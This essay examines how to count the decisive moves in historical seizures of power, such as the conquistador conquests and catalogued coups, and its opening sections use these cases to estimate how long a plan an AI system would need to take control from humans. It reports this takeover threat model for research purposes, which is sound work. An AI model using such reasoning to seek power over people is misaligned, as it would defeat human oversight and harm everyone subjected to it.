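# Counting the decisive moves in historical seizures of power

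## Why would anyone count the moves in a seizure of power?

In a seizure of power, a group takes control of a state or territory to which it has no accepted claim. Coups and conquests are familiar examples. Historians and political scientists study these events for what they reveal about the societies where they happen. Some writers on AI risk instead use them to judge how hard it would be for one or more AI systems to take control away from humans, which they call an AI takeover.

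One reason to count the moves is to estimate how long a plan an AI system would need to seize power. A move here is one unit of action by the party seizing power. If past seizures took only a handful of moves, an AI system that can put together a short plan might be able to attempt one. If they took hundreds, an AI system would have to carry out a long plan, and humans would have more chances to notice and stop it. This reasoning relies on human history because there are many past seizures of power and no AI takeovers to study. But two careful people can count the moves in the same seizure and get very different numbers, so the conclusion depends on how the moves are counted.

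The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that an AI system has a reason to seek control only if it cares about outcomes far enough ahead for the takeover to succeed and the resulting power to be useful. For example, a system that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from taking over the world if that would take longer than five minutes. How far ahead the system must care therefore depends on how fast it could take over, and Carlsmith expects many takeover plans to require a decent amount of patience. He concedes that this part of the argument is hazy, partly because it is unclear what horizon a takeover would require. Past seizures of power are one of the few places to look for an estimate of how long a takeover takes.

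### The conquistadors as precedents

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), a blog post for the research project AI Impacts, is a much-discussed attempt to learn from such cases. Kokotajlo was arguing against what he called a simple model of takeover, which he described in a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. In this model, a new AI system starts out in a laboratory with very little money and few resources, so it would need some god-like advantage to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. He offered three early sixteenth-century commanders as counterexamples. The figures below come from his post.

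| Commander | Force | Target | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons at the landing | the Aztec empire, several million people | April 1519 to the final assault of May 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers at arrival | the Inca empire, much bigger than the Aztec | 1532 to 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | usually about 1,000 men | strategic ports around the Indian Ocean | 1506 to 1513 |

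Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows very little about the place it is invading and spends part of its time on infighting. (Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him.) He thinks such a force doesn't need an overwhelming advantage, and he attributes the conquests to technology, strategy and diplomacy that were "better but not that much better". He traces the diplomatic skill to experience, such as the more than a century the Portuguese had spent taking ports and building forts around Africa. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and expert training would have conquered Mexico. He concludes that a takeover by a small AI system in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think.

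Kokotajlo attached several caveats. He was not a historian, he had not investigated the cases in detail, and he said that one set of case studies proves nothing about AI, even if it is suggestive. To address the charge of cherry-picking, he explained that after starting with Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period, went looking, and found Afonso, whom he had never heard of. That is some evidence against a fluke, but he searched only for successes. When a listener at the talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died, and he thought it likely that some attempts on India had failed too. Without the failures, a list of the moves in a successful conquest shows how many were enough on one occasion, but not how often the same moves would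 work.

The most discussed objection was about disease. Matthew Barnett, one of the readers Kokotajlo credits with raising it, argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases were the main cause of the American conquests. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Mexico, it wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command. Barnett also pointed to Africa, most of which Europeans failed to conquer until the late nineteenth century. He said many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs or the Incas, but their people had immunity to the same diseases.

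Kokotajlo replied that plague played no part in Afonso's success, and that even if disease had cut the Americans' strength by 90%, they would still have been far stronger on paper than the Spaniards. By his estimate, the lesson would then be that a force can take over a region 1,000 times its size rather than 10,000 times, which he still found striking. Barnett was not persuaded. He answered that a society that loses 90% of its people more or less stops functioning, so its power falls by much more than 90%, and that Afonso had mostly captured trading ports. The central question is whether the conquistadors could have won over and commanded local allies as easily in a society that disease had not thrown into disarray.

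Kokotajlo temporarily qualified his conclusion with the words "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew them after reading three long histories. Before part of that reading, a 1,400-page history of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, he recorded what he expected to conclude and how confident he was in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He gave an 80% chance that he would come to think Cortés had a better than 10% chance of winning without the help of disease, and afterwards marked the prediction correct. Cortés had already ruled Mexico for several months when smallpox arrived, and the Spaniards provoked the revolt against him by massacring nobles at a festival.

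This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Kokotajlo was grading his own forecasts against a nineteenth-century book. One reader criticised that choice because historians have since gained access to much more documentary material. The prediction was also so weak that it would have come out right even if smallpox had raised Cortés's chances from 15% to 90%. Kokotajlo estimated the chance without smallpox as definitely above 10% and possibly above 50%, so disease could still have contributed a great deal. His reading does support the weaker claim that Cortés had got a long way before the epidemic began.

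The dispute over disease matters for counting moves because a list of Cortés's moves would omit smallpox. An epidemic is not a move, since nobody in the Spanish party decided on it or carried it out. A reader who used the list as a recipe would have all the steps but would not know the circumstances in which Cortés took them.

Other writers have kept drawing on cases like these, usually with different measures of difficulty. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* emphasises how nearly Cortés failed and how much he needed his local allies, and concludes that humans might beat the first AI systems that try to conquer them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought of how a few people might use AI to seize a state, notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, which is a measure of the size of the force.

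### Elapsed time, number of moves and foresight

Kokotajlo compares the conquests by men, resources and years in his post and talk, but he doesn't count the moves in either. He comes closest in the talk, where he describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. A would-be ruler starts small, wins a battle, gains allies from the victory and uses them in the next one. In this account, Cortés and Pizarro gained power through "a series of episodes". Kokotajlo does not say how many episodes there were or how to tell where one ends and the next begins.

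Counting the moves helps us avoid using the number of years as a substitute, or assuming that a conquest with many stages was planned long in advance. Elapsed time, number of moves and foresight are separate quantities, as making bean soup shows. The soup simmers for two hours while the cook does nothing, whereas chopping and frying take ten minutes and include most of the steps. Somebody must have decided on soup the day before, because dried beans need to soak overnight, but the parsley may go in only because there happened to be some in the fridge.

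The conquests vary in the same way. Afonso's campaign lasted about seven years and, according to Kokotajlo, followed an ambitious plan that Afonso had helped the Portuguese king devise at the start. Cortés took about two years and set out with little more than rumours of a wealthy empire. The forty years in Pizarro's row of the table include decades when the Spaniards put down rebellions and fought one another.

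Foresight is the hardest of the three to judge from the historical record. Kokotajlo credits the conquistadors with long-term plans that worked, but later in the same post he writes that they were good at "making it up as they went along". Both statements can be true if the conquistadors settled on the goal early and improvised the steps, but they suggest very different answers about how far ahead an AI system would need to plan. Some historians would doubt that Cortés had much of a plan. Justin Lyons, reviewing Matthew Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) for HistoryNet, describes Restall's Cortés as a man bumbling through a culture he did not understand, in control of nothing and no one. Restall credits the victories to other captains, smallpox and thousands of native allies. If he is right, the conquest of Mexico involved a great many moves but very little planning.

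Pizarro's case differs again because he interviewed Cortés before his own expedition. Some of his foresight came from Cortés, so he did not have to invent a strategy from nothing.

A large number of moves implies a long plan only if the actors had to work out the later moves before making the earlier ones. An actor who can see the result of each move before choosing the next may get through a long series without ever planning more than a step or two ahead. This difference matters a good deal for AI systems. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, for example, distinguish systems with short-term goals from systems that plan their own long-term strategies.

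### What a count requires

Suppose two people watch a cook make a meal and write down the steps. Each is a coder, a person or program that goes through a record and notes down units by a written rule. The first writes "prepare, cook, serve" and reports three steps. The second lists soaking the beans, chopping the onion, chopping the carrot, frying both, adding the beans, adding water, simmering, salting and serving, and reports nine. Neither made a mistake, but they worked at different grains, where grain is how finely a coder divides a course of events.

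The second coder's total of nine steps also depends on the window, the stretch of time within which steps count. If the window starts when the cook picks up the knife, it excludes soaking and the total is eight. If it runs from the trip to the shop through the washing-up, the total is eleven.

A person who wants only the steps that mattered also needs a test. If the test is "Would the soup fail without it?", the soaking probably counts and the carrot doesn't. If it is "Would a guest notice?", the carrot might count too. To make two coders' results comparable, somebody has to choose the test beforehand and put it in a codebook, the written rules that every coder follows. Even then the coders may apply the rules differently, since one may think that soup without salt has failed.

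Any count of decisive moves depends on four choices: what counts as one move, what makes a move decisive, what period the count covers and who does the coding. All four are open in Kokotajlo's account of Cortés. He describes in a single entry how Cortés left 200 men to guard the captive emperor, marched to the coast, defeated the newly arrived Spaniards and took the survivors into his own army. A coder could count that as one move or four. Whether the march was decisive depends on what would have happened if Cortés had stayed in the capital, which nobody observed. The period could end with the fall of the capital in 1521, or later, when the Spaniards broke their treaties with their allies and asserted control over the region. A coder who shares Restall's view would credit other captains, or the Tlaxcalans who fought alongside the Spaniards, with actions that a more traditional historian would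 credit to Cortés.

No published study appears to have made these choices explicitly and then counted decisive moves across a set of historical seizures. The nearest relative may be *Analytical history* (2017), which sets out a method for breaking historical episodes into simple modules, collecting many cases of each module and testing the resulting pattern on new evidence. If a hundred episodes of one kind had all failed, for example, a researcher would expect the next one to fail. Because the aim is to predict how a type of episode will turn out, the method does not need a count of the moves inside each seizure. Quantitative research on coups is usually even less detailed. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026), for instance, presents a statistical model of whether people join a coup when each is unsure what the others will do. It separates how desirable a coup is, how strong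 the regime is and how good the participants' information is, but its unit is the whole coup.

Evidence on how well a count of moves would work has to come from related measurement problems. Political scientists have had to decide what qualifies as a coup and when one has succeeded, and researchers in several fields have measured how closely people agree when they divide a continuous record into units.

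## What do existing catalogues of coups count, and do they agree?

Political scientists have compiled lists of coups for at least sixty years. Each entry is a whole seizure of power, or an attempt at one, with a country, a date and an outcome. Whole coups are much easier to count than the moves within them, because a successful coup removes a leader in public view, newspapers usually report it within days, and the coder doesn't have to divide it into parts. If careful researchers still arrive at different totals, people who count moves should expect to disagree too. They could avoid some disputes by choosing well-documented cases, since many disagreements about coups are over whether an obscure event happened at all. Disputes about definitions would be harder to avoid.

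In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Powell and Thyne compared fourteen earlier lists of coups and found that the compilers disagreed about who can carry out a coup and what methods qualify. They suspected that the political scientist Claude Welch had been too optimistic in 1970 when he described a coup as "a sharp, clear event, easy to date and (if successful) possible to document". They then wrote their own definition and checked every event on the fourteen lists against it.

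### Powell and Thyne's definition

Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an "illegal and overt" attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting chief executive. Each part of the definition excludes events that someone else might count.

Powell and Thyne count an event only if it targets the chief executive. In 1959 the Argentine military forced President Frondizi's cabinet to resign, but Frondizi stayed in office, so they do not count it.

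Powell and Thyne require the perpetrators to belong to the state, as soldiers, security officers or civilian members of the government. Half of the earlier compilers had limited coups to the armed forces or something close to it. Powell and Thyne thought this would bias a list towards successes, because civilian politicians often start a coup alone and the army decides later whether to support them. A military-only rule would have missed the 1962 attempt by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, which failed because he could not win over the military. Foreign governments may help but cannot lead. Powell and Thyne therefore count the 1953 overthrow of Iran's prime minister Mosaddeq, which Iranians carried out with help from the CIA, but not the 1979 fall of Uganda's Idi Amin, whom the Tanzanian army overthrew.

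Powell and Thyne require the attempt to be illegal, but not necessarily violent. They exclude a Thai general's blunt advice to the prime minister to step down in 2008, for example, because it was legal pressure. They also exclude plots and rumours, which are hard to verify because large news organisations often ignore them, and which governments sometimes invent as an excuse for repression.

Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. Under this rule, the Soviet officials who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne admit that the threshold is "somewhat arbitrary". They considered asking instead whether the conspirators had installed a government of their own choosing, a test they thought had a stronger basis in theory. But a coder can apply that test only by knowing what the conspirators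 wanted, and coup leaders almost always claim to want freedom and democracy. Some do not want to govern. The leaders of the 2005 coup in Mauritania held elections and barred members of the military from standing. The seven-day rule is easier to check, though a coder could end a seizure at other points.

### From 2,141 candidates to 457 attempts

The fourteen lists gave Powell and Thyne 2,141 candidate entries for the years 1950 to 2006. Many lacked a month or a day. After matching these with dated entries from other lists, they had 1,259 alleged coups. For 377 of them, or 30%, at least two lists agreed on the exact date and the outcome. Powell and Thyne searched newspapers and other records for the remaining 882 and could confirm only 73, which left about 450 events. They then added a few that the lists had missed or that had happened since. The final catalogue has 457 attempts from 1950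 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed.

The 30% figure understates how much the compilers agreed. Three of the lists covered only one region, four ended before 1980, and several recorded only successful coups, so many events had little chance of appearing on more than one list. The figure also differs from the measures researchers use to test agreement between coders, who read the same material and follow the same rules.

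Powell and Thyne sorted the rejected events by reason.

| Reason for rejection | Events |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the event happened | 171 |
| No overt attempt to take power (mostly plots and rumours) | 167 |
| Fighting by rebels or insurgents | 153 |
| Too little information to tell which event the compiler meant | 89 |
| Seizure of extra power by the sitting leader | 52 |
| Chief executive was not the target | 46 |
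| Legal removal of the executive | 45 |
| Popular protest | 43 |
| Assassination attempt from outside the government or without a wider conspiracy | 25 |
| Action by foreign governments or mercenaries | 18 |

These add up to 809, which matches the total in the paper's text but not the 811 in its table. The text also gives 139 for the events with too little information, but that must be a slip, because only 89 fits both the total and the percentage in the table. The paper also reports seven additions but names ten. One of the ten is Russia in 1991, presumably the attempt against Gorbachev, which suggests that a merged list can omit even a very famous coup.

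Powell and Thyne stress that the events they rejected were errors only by their definition, and that most fitted what the original compiler had intended. About a third of the rejections came from missing evidence or missing dates. For example, one compiler recorded a single successful coup in the Dominican Republic in 1961 without a month or day, while others listed coups on three different dates that year. The other two thirds came mainly from the definition. Whether a rebel offensive in El Salvador in 1981 was a coup attempt, for instance, depends on whether outsiders can carry one out, which better archives would not settle.

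Powell and Thyne rejected between 16% and 49% of the entries on each list. The highest share was for a list of Latin American coups that included a lot of insurgent fighting. But the compilers agreed on a core of clear cases. By the paper's figures, an event that Powell and Thyne kept had appeared on nearly five of the fourteen lists on average, compared with about one and a half for an event they rejected.

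### The catalogues in use now

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, is a much larger catalogue. Version 2.2.2 contains 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, which the Center divides into 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. It covers more years than Powell and Thyne's 2011 paper and has broader rules, which include conspiracies that never became attempts and some seizures of power by rebels and by sitting leaders. The Center classifies the events of 6 January 2021 in the United States as both a "dissident coup" and an "auto-coup", its term for a sitting leader's attempt to seize power.

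The Cline Center's total has also grown because it keeps reconsidering old events. Its 2020 edition had 943 events, according to Chansirik's *Documenting Coups D'état That Occurred After World War II*. More than half of the growth since then has come from other researchers' lists. In January 2025 the Center added 66 events after reviewing the ones that Powell and Thyne had discarded, and in February 2026 it added 47 more from Colpus, a rival dataset. The 2025 review was possible because Powell and Thyne (2011) had published all their candidate events, with codes showing why they had rejected any they left out. For version 2.0.0, the Center also removed events that lacked two sources, as well as variables on which its coders agreed too rarely.

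*Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015* (Marshall and Marshall, 2016) describes a list of coups kept by the Center for Systemic Peace, a research organisation. The list covers countries with more than 500,000 people and has separate categories for successful coups, failed attempts, discovered plots and alleged plots. A coup counts as successful only if the new leader exercises effective authority for at least a month, so a junta that lasted two weeks would be listed as a failure, though Powell and Thyne would count it as a success. Marshall and Marshall are confident that their list of successful coups is complete, less confident about failed attempts, and least confident about plots.

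The catalogue also lists the changes of leader that it does not count as coups, and some of the distinctions are narrow. It classes the fall of Egypt's Hosni Mubarak in 2011 as a resignation because mass protests drove him out, even though he handed his authority to a council of generals. A coder who gave more weight to the handover might reasonably have called it a coup. A later edition extends the list to 2021, according to *Coups d'Etat 1946-2021*, a Princeton University library guide.

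Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) built Colpus, described in *Varieties of Coups D'état*, to record who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how they were connected to the regime. They started from data prepared for *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (Aksoy, Carter and Wright 2015), which applied a stricter definition to each case on Powell and Thyne's list. At least one perpetrator had to be a serving member of the military or security forces, and somebody had to move troops or weapons or announce publicly that the leader was out.

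Aksoy and his co-authors removed two successful coups from Powell and Thyne's list, in the Central African Republic in 1979 and Afghanistan in 1992, because the people who took power had broken with the regime earlier. They also merged Powell and Thyne's entries for Congo-Brazzaville on 3 August and 30 August 1968. Soldiers removed the president on 3 August and reinstated him a day later. An officer then set up a rival council, fighting broke out at the end of the month, and on 4 September the officer announced that the president had resigned. Aksoy and his co-authors worked from much the same history as Powell and Thyne but treated all of these events as a single change of regime.

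Powell and Thyne cite the 1994 killing of Rwanda's President Habyarimana as an example of an assassination that was not a coup, on the grounds that the killers came from outside the government. The 2015 study, however, lists his removal as a successful coup.

Aksoy, Carter and Wright also had to decide whether each failed coup would have replaced the whole regime or only its leader if it had succeeded. They considered facts such as the plotters' rank and ethnic group, but acknowledged that the final judgement was subjective and gave a written reason for each case. Identifying the decisive moves in a seizure of power requires many judgements of the same kind.

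All of these catalogues share earlier sources. Powell and Thyne drew on the Center for Systemic Peace's list, and Marshall and Marshall later checked theirs against Powell and Thyne's. Colpus was developed from Powell and Thyne's list, and the Cline Center has drawn on all three. When two catalogues agree about an event, one may have taken it from the other.

### A withdrawn version and an unfinished list

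Coders also make plain mistakes. The Cline Center released version 2.2.1 on 10 February 2026, then replaced it a week later and withdrew the earlier data files because it had wrongly labelled one event a conspiracy. Its notice gives only the event's number, 40411262025, which appears to combine 404, the code for Guinea-Bissau in a standard numbering of states, with the date 26 November 2025. Army officers announced on state television that day that they had deposed President Umaro Sissoco Embaló (Dawn, *Army seizes power in Guinea-Bissau*, 2025). The label was wrong because the Cline Center uses "conspiracy" for a plot that the authorities discover and stop at the planning stage.

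This mistake was easy to catch because the coup was recent and well reported. It is harder to establish what kind of event it was. The officers acted a day before the planned announcement of election results, and many people suspected that Embaló had arranged his own removal to avoid defeat. allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026) reports that he has always denied this and that the military was still in power a year later, long enough to pass both the seven-day test and the one-month test. In Modern Ghana's *Guinea-Bissau coup*, the coup researcher Salah Ben Hammou finds no definitive evidence that Embaló was involved. If such evidence appeared, coders would have to decide whether a president who wanted soldiers to remove him had been "unseated".

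Powell and Thyne are still revising their list. On 29 August 2026 they added a coup attempt in Niger that had begun that day, and promised to code the outcome within a week, as their rule requires. They also warned that larger updates in the following weeks would bring "substantial revisions". Anyone who quotes a total from one of these catalogues therefore needs to give the version too.

### Which events the sources miss

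Compilers rely heavily on English-language news. In their 2011 catalogue, 77% of the sources Powell and Thyne cite come from the *New York Times*. To test for bias, they checked whether the alleged coups they could not verify were concentrated in particular regions or years, and found no significant pattern.

Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023), in *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, argue that this check could not have worked. If the earlier compilers had relied on the same newspapers, they would have missed the same events, and the two datasets would agree even though both were incomplete. The criticism carries some weight because Powell was criticising his own catalogue.

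To look for missing events, the three researchers built a new list for Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia from 1949 to 1968. Without consulting existing catalogues, they searched in English and Arabic through regional newspapers, histories, memoirs, and declassified British and American documents, and found 62 candidate events. They then compared their results with seven catalogues: the four already described and those by Singh, by Bjørnskov and Rode, and by Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz. The counts for Syria were as follows.

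| Catalogue | Successful | Failed | Plots and rumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 6 | 3 | not counted |
| Center for Systemic Peace | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Cline Center | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| Singh | 7 | 5 | not counted |
| Bjørnskov and Rode | 6 | 2 | not counted |
| Colpus | 12 | 6 | not counted |
| Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz | 6 | 3 | not counted |
| Ben Hammou and colleagues | 12 | 6 | 19 |

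Western newspapers reported all twelve successful coups on the new list, and each was already in at least one catalogue. Ben Hammou and colleagues conclude that the existing data on successful and failed coups are largely adequate, and they attribute the remaining differences to definitions and ambiguous cases. That seems right about missing events but generous about totals, because the catalogues' counts of successful coups in Syria over those twenty years range from six to twelve.

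Coups are hard to count partly because they can come in clusters. The new list has four Syrian entries between 28 March and 13 April 1962, three successes and one failure. A coder who saw those seventeen days as one crisis would record fewer. The first two successes are four days apart, so whether the first passes the seven-day test depends on whether the second removed the people the first had put in power.

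Coverage of failed coups was good but often vague. Powell and Thyne included an attempt in Syria in August 1968. The Colpus researchers reclassified it as a plot because the only reports they found came from one Lebanese newspaper more than a week later. Ben Hammou and colleagues found that other regional newspapers had reported the attempt at the time, including fighting between army units in Aleppo. They also found that leading historians of Syria, some of whom the Colpus researchers had cited for other events, treated it as a real attempt. They are still unsure who led it.

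The largest gaps were in plots. The new list has 19 plots and rumours for Syria, compared with four and five in the two catalogues that record them. Those catalogues include only Syrian plots that had appeared in the *New York Times* or in *Keesing's*, a digest of world news. In Jordan, Ben Hammou and colleagues found 12 plots and rumours, of which the Center for Systemic Peace had two and the Cline Center one. After the assassination of King Abdullah in 1951, two groups of officers were plotting at the same time to put different princes on the throne, and no existing catalogue included either plot. The existing catalogues had no plots for Saudi Arabia, while the new list has nine. In one of them, in 1955, officers planned to abolish the monarchy. The authorities tried and executed them, and the relevant Western media never mentioned the plot.

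These omissions can affect conclusions about political stability. Scholars often describe the Arab monarchies as stable, partly because they appear to have had very few coups. But Jordan's king faced a new plot every few months in 1963, and his monarchy seems to have only narrowly survived them.

The study covers only three undemocratic countries in one region, so the proportion of missing plots may be different elsewhere. Ben Hammou and colleagues suspect that it could be higher in places that interested Western readers less. Some of the plots they found may never have existed. In 1979 Saddam Hussein used allegations of a plot, which many observers doubted, to purge his rivals in Iraq's ruling party. Local newspapers under an authoritarian government may print such claims without being able to question them. A longer list of plots can therefore contain more real conspiracies, more invented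 ones, or both, and a coder has to check the evidence for each plot to tell which are real.

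## What counts as one move?

Counting the moves in a coup requires dividing it into parts, and philosophers have argued for almost seventy years about how to divide even a very simple action.

Their standard example involves a change of government. In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe imagines a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Somebody has contaminated the source with a slow poison that nobody notices until it is too late for a cure. The people in the house are party chiefs who control a great state, are exterminating the Jews and may be planning a world war. The person who contaminated the source expects better people to govern once the chiefs are dead, and the man at the pump knows all this. The man moves his arm, operates the pump, replenishes the water supply and poisons the inhabitants. Anscombe asks whether he is performing four actions or one.

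### One action or four?

She counts one action. As Pfeifer explains in *Actions and Other Events* (1989), a book about this dispute, she thinks that in these circumstances, moving his arm with his fingers round the handle is operating the pump, and is also poisoning the household. Each further description takes in more of the surroundings, but the man does nothing extra to make it true.

Changing the government is harder to add to the list. We can find further descriptions of an action by repeatedly asking "Why?", but Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* points out that the answers may eventually refer to the future rather than to anything happening now, and then they express only the intention behind the action. While the man pumps, nobody has changed the government, and whether anybody does depends on who replaces the chiefs. A coder who followed Anscombe would record one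 action, done with the aim of changing the government.

An action can also be intentional under one description and accidental under another. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from God and the Good Life, gives the example of someone who throws a baseball in the air and breaks a window. The Spaniards who massacred nobles in Mexico presumably meant to kill the nobles but not to start the revolt that followed. A codebook that counts only intentional moves would have to specify which description coders should use.

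Donald Davidson agreed with Anscombe. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson says the man does one thing, which has four descriptions. Davidson also proposed that two events are the same if and only if they have the same causes and effects. This test doesn't help a coder much, because causes and effects are events too, so she would have to know which events are the same before she could apply it. Davidson later gave the test up.

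Alvin Goldman defended the opposite answer in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). He held that an act consists of a person exemplifying a property at a time, and that two acts are the same only if the person, the property and the time are all the same. Moving one's arm and poisoning a household are different properties, so the man at the pump performs at least four acts. Goldman relied partly on the word "by". John turns on the light by flipping the switch, but he doesn't flip the switch by turning on the light. Nothing can stand in a one-way relation to itself, so the two acts must differ. He also argued that such acts can differ in what they cause. If Donald shoots someone dead, his pulling the trigger causes the gun to fire, but it sounds wrong to say that his killing the victim does.

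Pfeifer sides with Davidson. He argues that "by" can work in both directions, because in the right circumstances a driver could both signal by raising his arm and raise his arm by signalling. He also thinks Goldman's argument from causes creates a problem for Goldman's own theory. Goldman says a killing consists in causing a death, but pulling the trigger causes the death too, so it is unclear what separates the two acts.

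Goldman's total is also hard to limit. He treats running a mile and running it at eight miles an hour as separate acts, so every adverb that truly describes the run adds another. But when a person does one act by doing another, Goldman groups them into what he calls an act-tree. Pfeifer draws one for Donald's shooting of Alvin, with eight acts from moving a finger to taking revenge. Donald's whistling at the same moment belongs to a separate tree. A coder who counted trees would get one for the shooting, as Anscombe would. The metaphysical disagreement would remain but no longer affect the total.

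In *The Time of a Killing* (1971), Judith Jarvis Thomson considers when a killing happens. Suppose Donald shoots Alvin at noon and Alvin dies at midnight. If the shooting is the killing, Donald killed Alvin twelve hours before Alvin died, which sounds absurd. Thomson came to treat a killing as a longer event that includes the shooting and some of its effects. Defenders of the one-action view reply that a later event can make a new description of an action possible without changing when the action happened. A woman may give birth to a president, though nobody can describe the birth that way for decades. The disagreement matters to a coder when an action starts inside the window and its effect comes after the window closes. On Thomson's view, the slow poisoning would still be under way when the window closed, and the coder might not be able to count it.

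In *Action and Responsibility* (1965), Joel Feinberg described the "accordion effect", which lets us describe an action narrowly or broaden the description to include its consequences. If a man turns a key, which opens a door, which startles the woman inside, we can say that he turned the key, opened the door or startled her. "Cortés conquered Mexico" is close to the extreme of the broad kind of description. If there is no limit on which consequences we can include, any seizure of power counts as one move.

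One possible limit on the accordion effect comes from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who held roughly that one person does not cause another person's free and deliberate act. Under that limit, a general's action could include giving an order but not what his soldiers freely chose to do. Feinberg criticised the principle. A codebook has to specify whether it applies, since almost everything in a seizure of power is done through other people.

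These arguments mostly concern one person's movement and its results, but a seizure of power also has parts. The philosopher Millgram, who also discusses Anscombe's pump, distinguishes actions that widen to include later results from actions that combine with others to make up a larger whole, as scoring a point does. Three companies marching to three buildings are parts of one operation, so there are three marches even if Anscombe is right. Pumping has parts too, since the man raises and lowers his arm many times, and Anscombe counts all the strokes as a single movement.

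The philosopher Monroe Beardsley, whom Pfeifer quotes, pointed out that the question has uses outside philosophy, for instance in international affairs, where scholars count events of a certain kind and chart how often they occur. Those scholars need a rule that two people will apply the same way, but they don't need to know how many actions there really are.

### How the permitted actions fix a plan's length

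Computer scientists who write planning programs decide in advance what counts as one move. They give the program a starting situation, a goal and a set of permitted actions, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. A plan is a sequence of permitted actions that leads from the start to the goal, and its length is the number of actions it contains. The length is therefore undefined until the permitted actions are specified.

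Programmers often add macro-actions, single actions that stand for a fixed sequence of existing ones. These can reduce the number of actions in the shortest plan but can't increase it, because every old plan is still available. Carrying out a given plan produces the same events whether the plan uses a macro-action or lists each step.

In *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (1999), Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh generalised the idea for programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. Their units, called "options", each consist of the situations in which the program may start the option, a rule for choosing actions while it runs, and the probability of stopping in each situation. An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step. In one example, a program has to cross four rooms on a grid. Options such as "go to that doorway" let it plan room by room instead of cell by cell.

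The same thing happens with a military order. Suppose a general wants to take a railway station, and a very thorough historian records what his side did:

1. The general orders a captain to take the station.
2. The captain wakes forty soldiers.
3. The captain divides them into two squads.
4. One squad marches to the front entrance.
5. The other squad marches to the goods yard.
6. The squad at the front disarms the guards.
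7. The squad in the yard locks the gate.
8. The captain tells the stationmaster that a regiment is on its way, which is untrue.
9. The captain takes the keys.
10. The captain locks the ticket hall.
11. The captain posts sentries.
12. The captain sends a runner to the general.

The plan has twelve steps if the permitted actions are the ones on this list, but one if "take the station" is itself a permitted action. Planning researchers may also count stages, each of which can include several simultaneous actions. The squads march together, then do their separate jobs at the same time, so the twelve actions fit into ten stages.

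The one-step plan is much easier to find than a twelve-step one. If the planner has twenty permitted actions at every step, there are 20¹², or about 4 × 10¹⁵, possible sequences of twelve. If "take the station" is added as a twenty-first action, a planner that tries one-step plans first has only 21 to check. But the general can use the short plan only because his captain and soldiers know how to carry it out. Someone else trained them earlier, and a count of the general's steps leaves out that work.

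### Three rules for historical texts

A coder needs a rule for extracting moves from a historian's account, because the account doesn't list the permitted actions. The coder could count each statement that somebody did something, each order or decision by the leadership, or each point at which the actors had a real alternative.

The sociologist Roberto Franzosi has developed the statement rule furthest, in a method he later named quantitative narrative analysis. The coder breaks a text into statements, each with a subject, a verb and usually an object, and attaches details such as time, place, number and reason to each part. In *Narrative as Data* (1998), Franzosi demonstrates the method on a single paragraph by the historian Roland Mousnier about a 1635 tax revolt in Bordeaux.

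Franzosi codes that paragraph into about 35 statements. Roughly a quarter of them describe what the authorities, their helpers or bystanders did, and someone counting only the rebels' moves would drop these. In seven places, a verb such as "want", "try" or "persuade" takes a second statement as its object. For example, "rebels want" and "rebels control the city gate" are separate statements, though Mousnier never reports that the rebels controlled the gate. Merging these pairs would reduce the total to about 28. Anscombe's problem also applies to the actors. Franzosi finds 24 of them, but notes that many are the same people under different names, since "rebels" covers the tavern keepers, cask makers and craftsmen whom Mousnier has already mentioned.

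Franzosi built the method to study a seizure of power, the rise of Italian fascism from 1919 to 1922. His 1998 paper uses *Il Lavoro*, a socialist newspaper in Genoa. His 2013 work, *The Rise of Italian Fascism (1919-1922)*, uses the official newspapers of the Socialist and Fascist parties.

| Newspaper | Articles | Statements | Statements per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Il Lavoro* | 15,146 | 16,745 | 1.1 |
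| *Avanti!* (Socialist Party) | 17,894 | 139,530 | 7.8 |
| *Il Popolo d'Italia* (Fascist Party) | 19,871 | 93,558 | 4.7 |

All three totals cover the same four years, yet one is more than eight times another. Changes in how coders worked between the two projects and the length of the articles may each explain part of the gap. Nobody could work out the number of moves in the fascist seizure of power from these totals. Statement counts are more trustworthy for tracking change over time. The monthly numbers of violent acts by fascists reported in the two party newspapers rise and fall together, except in the summer of 1922, even though the papers were bitter enemies.

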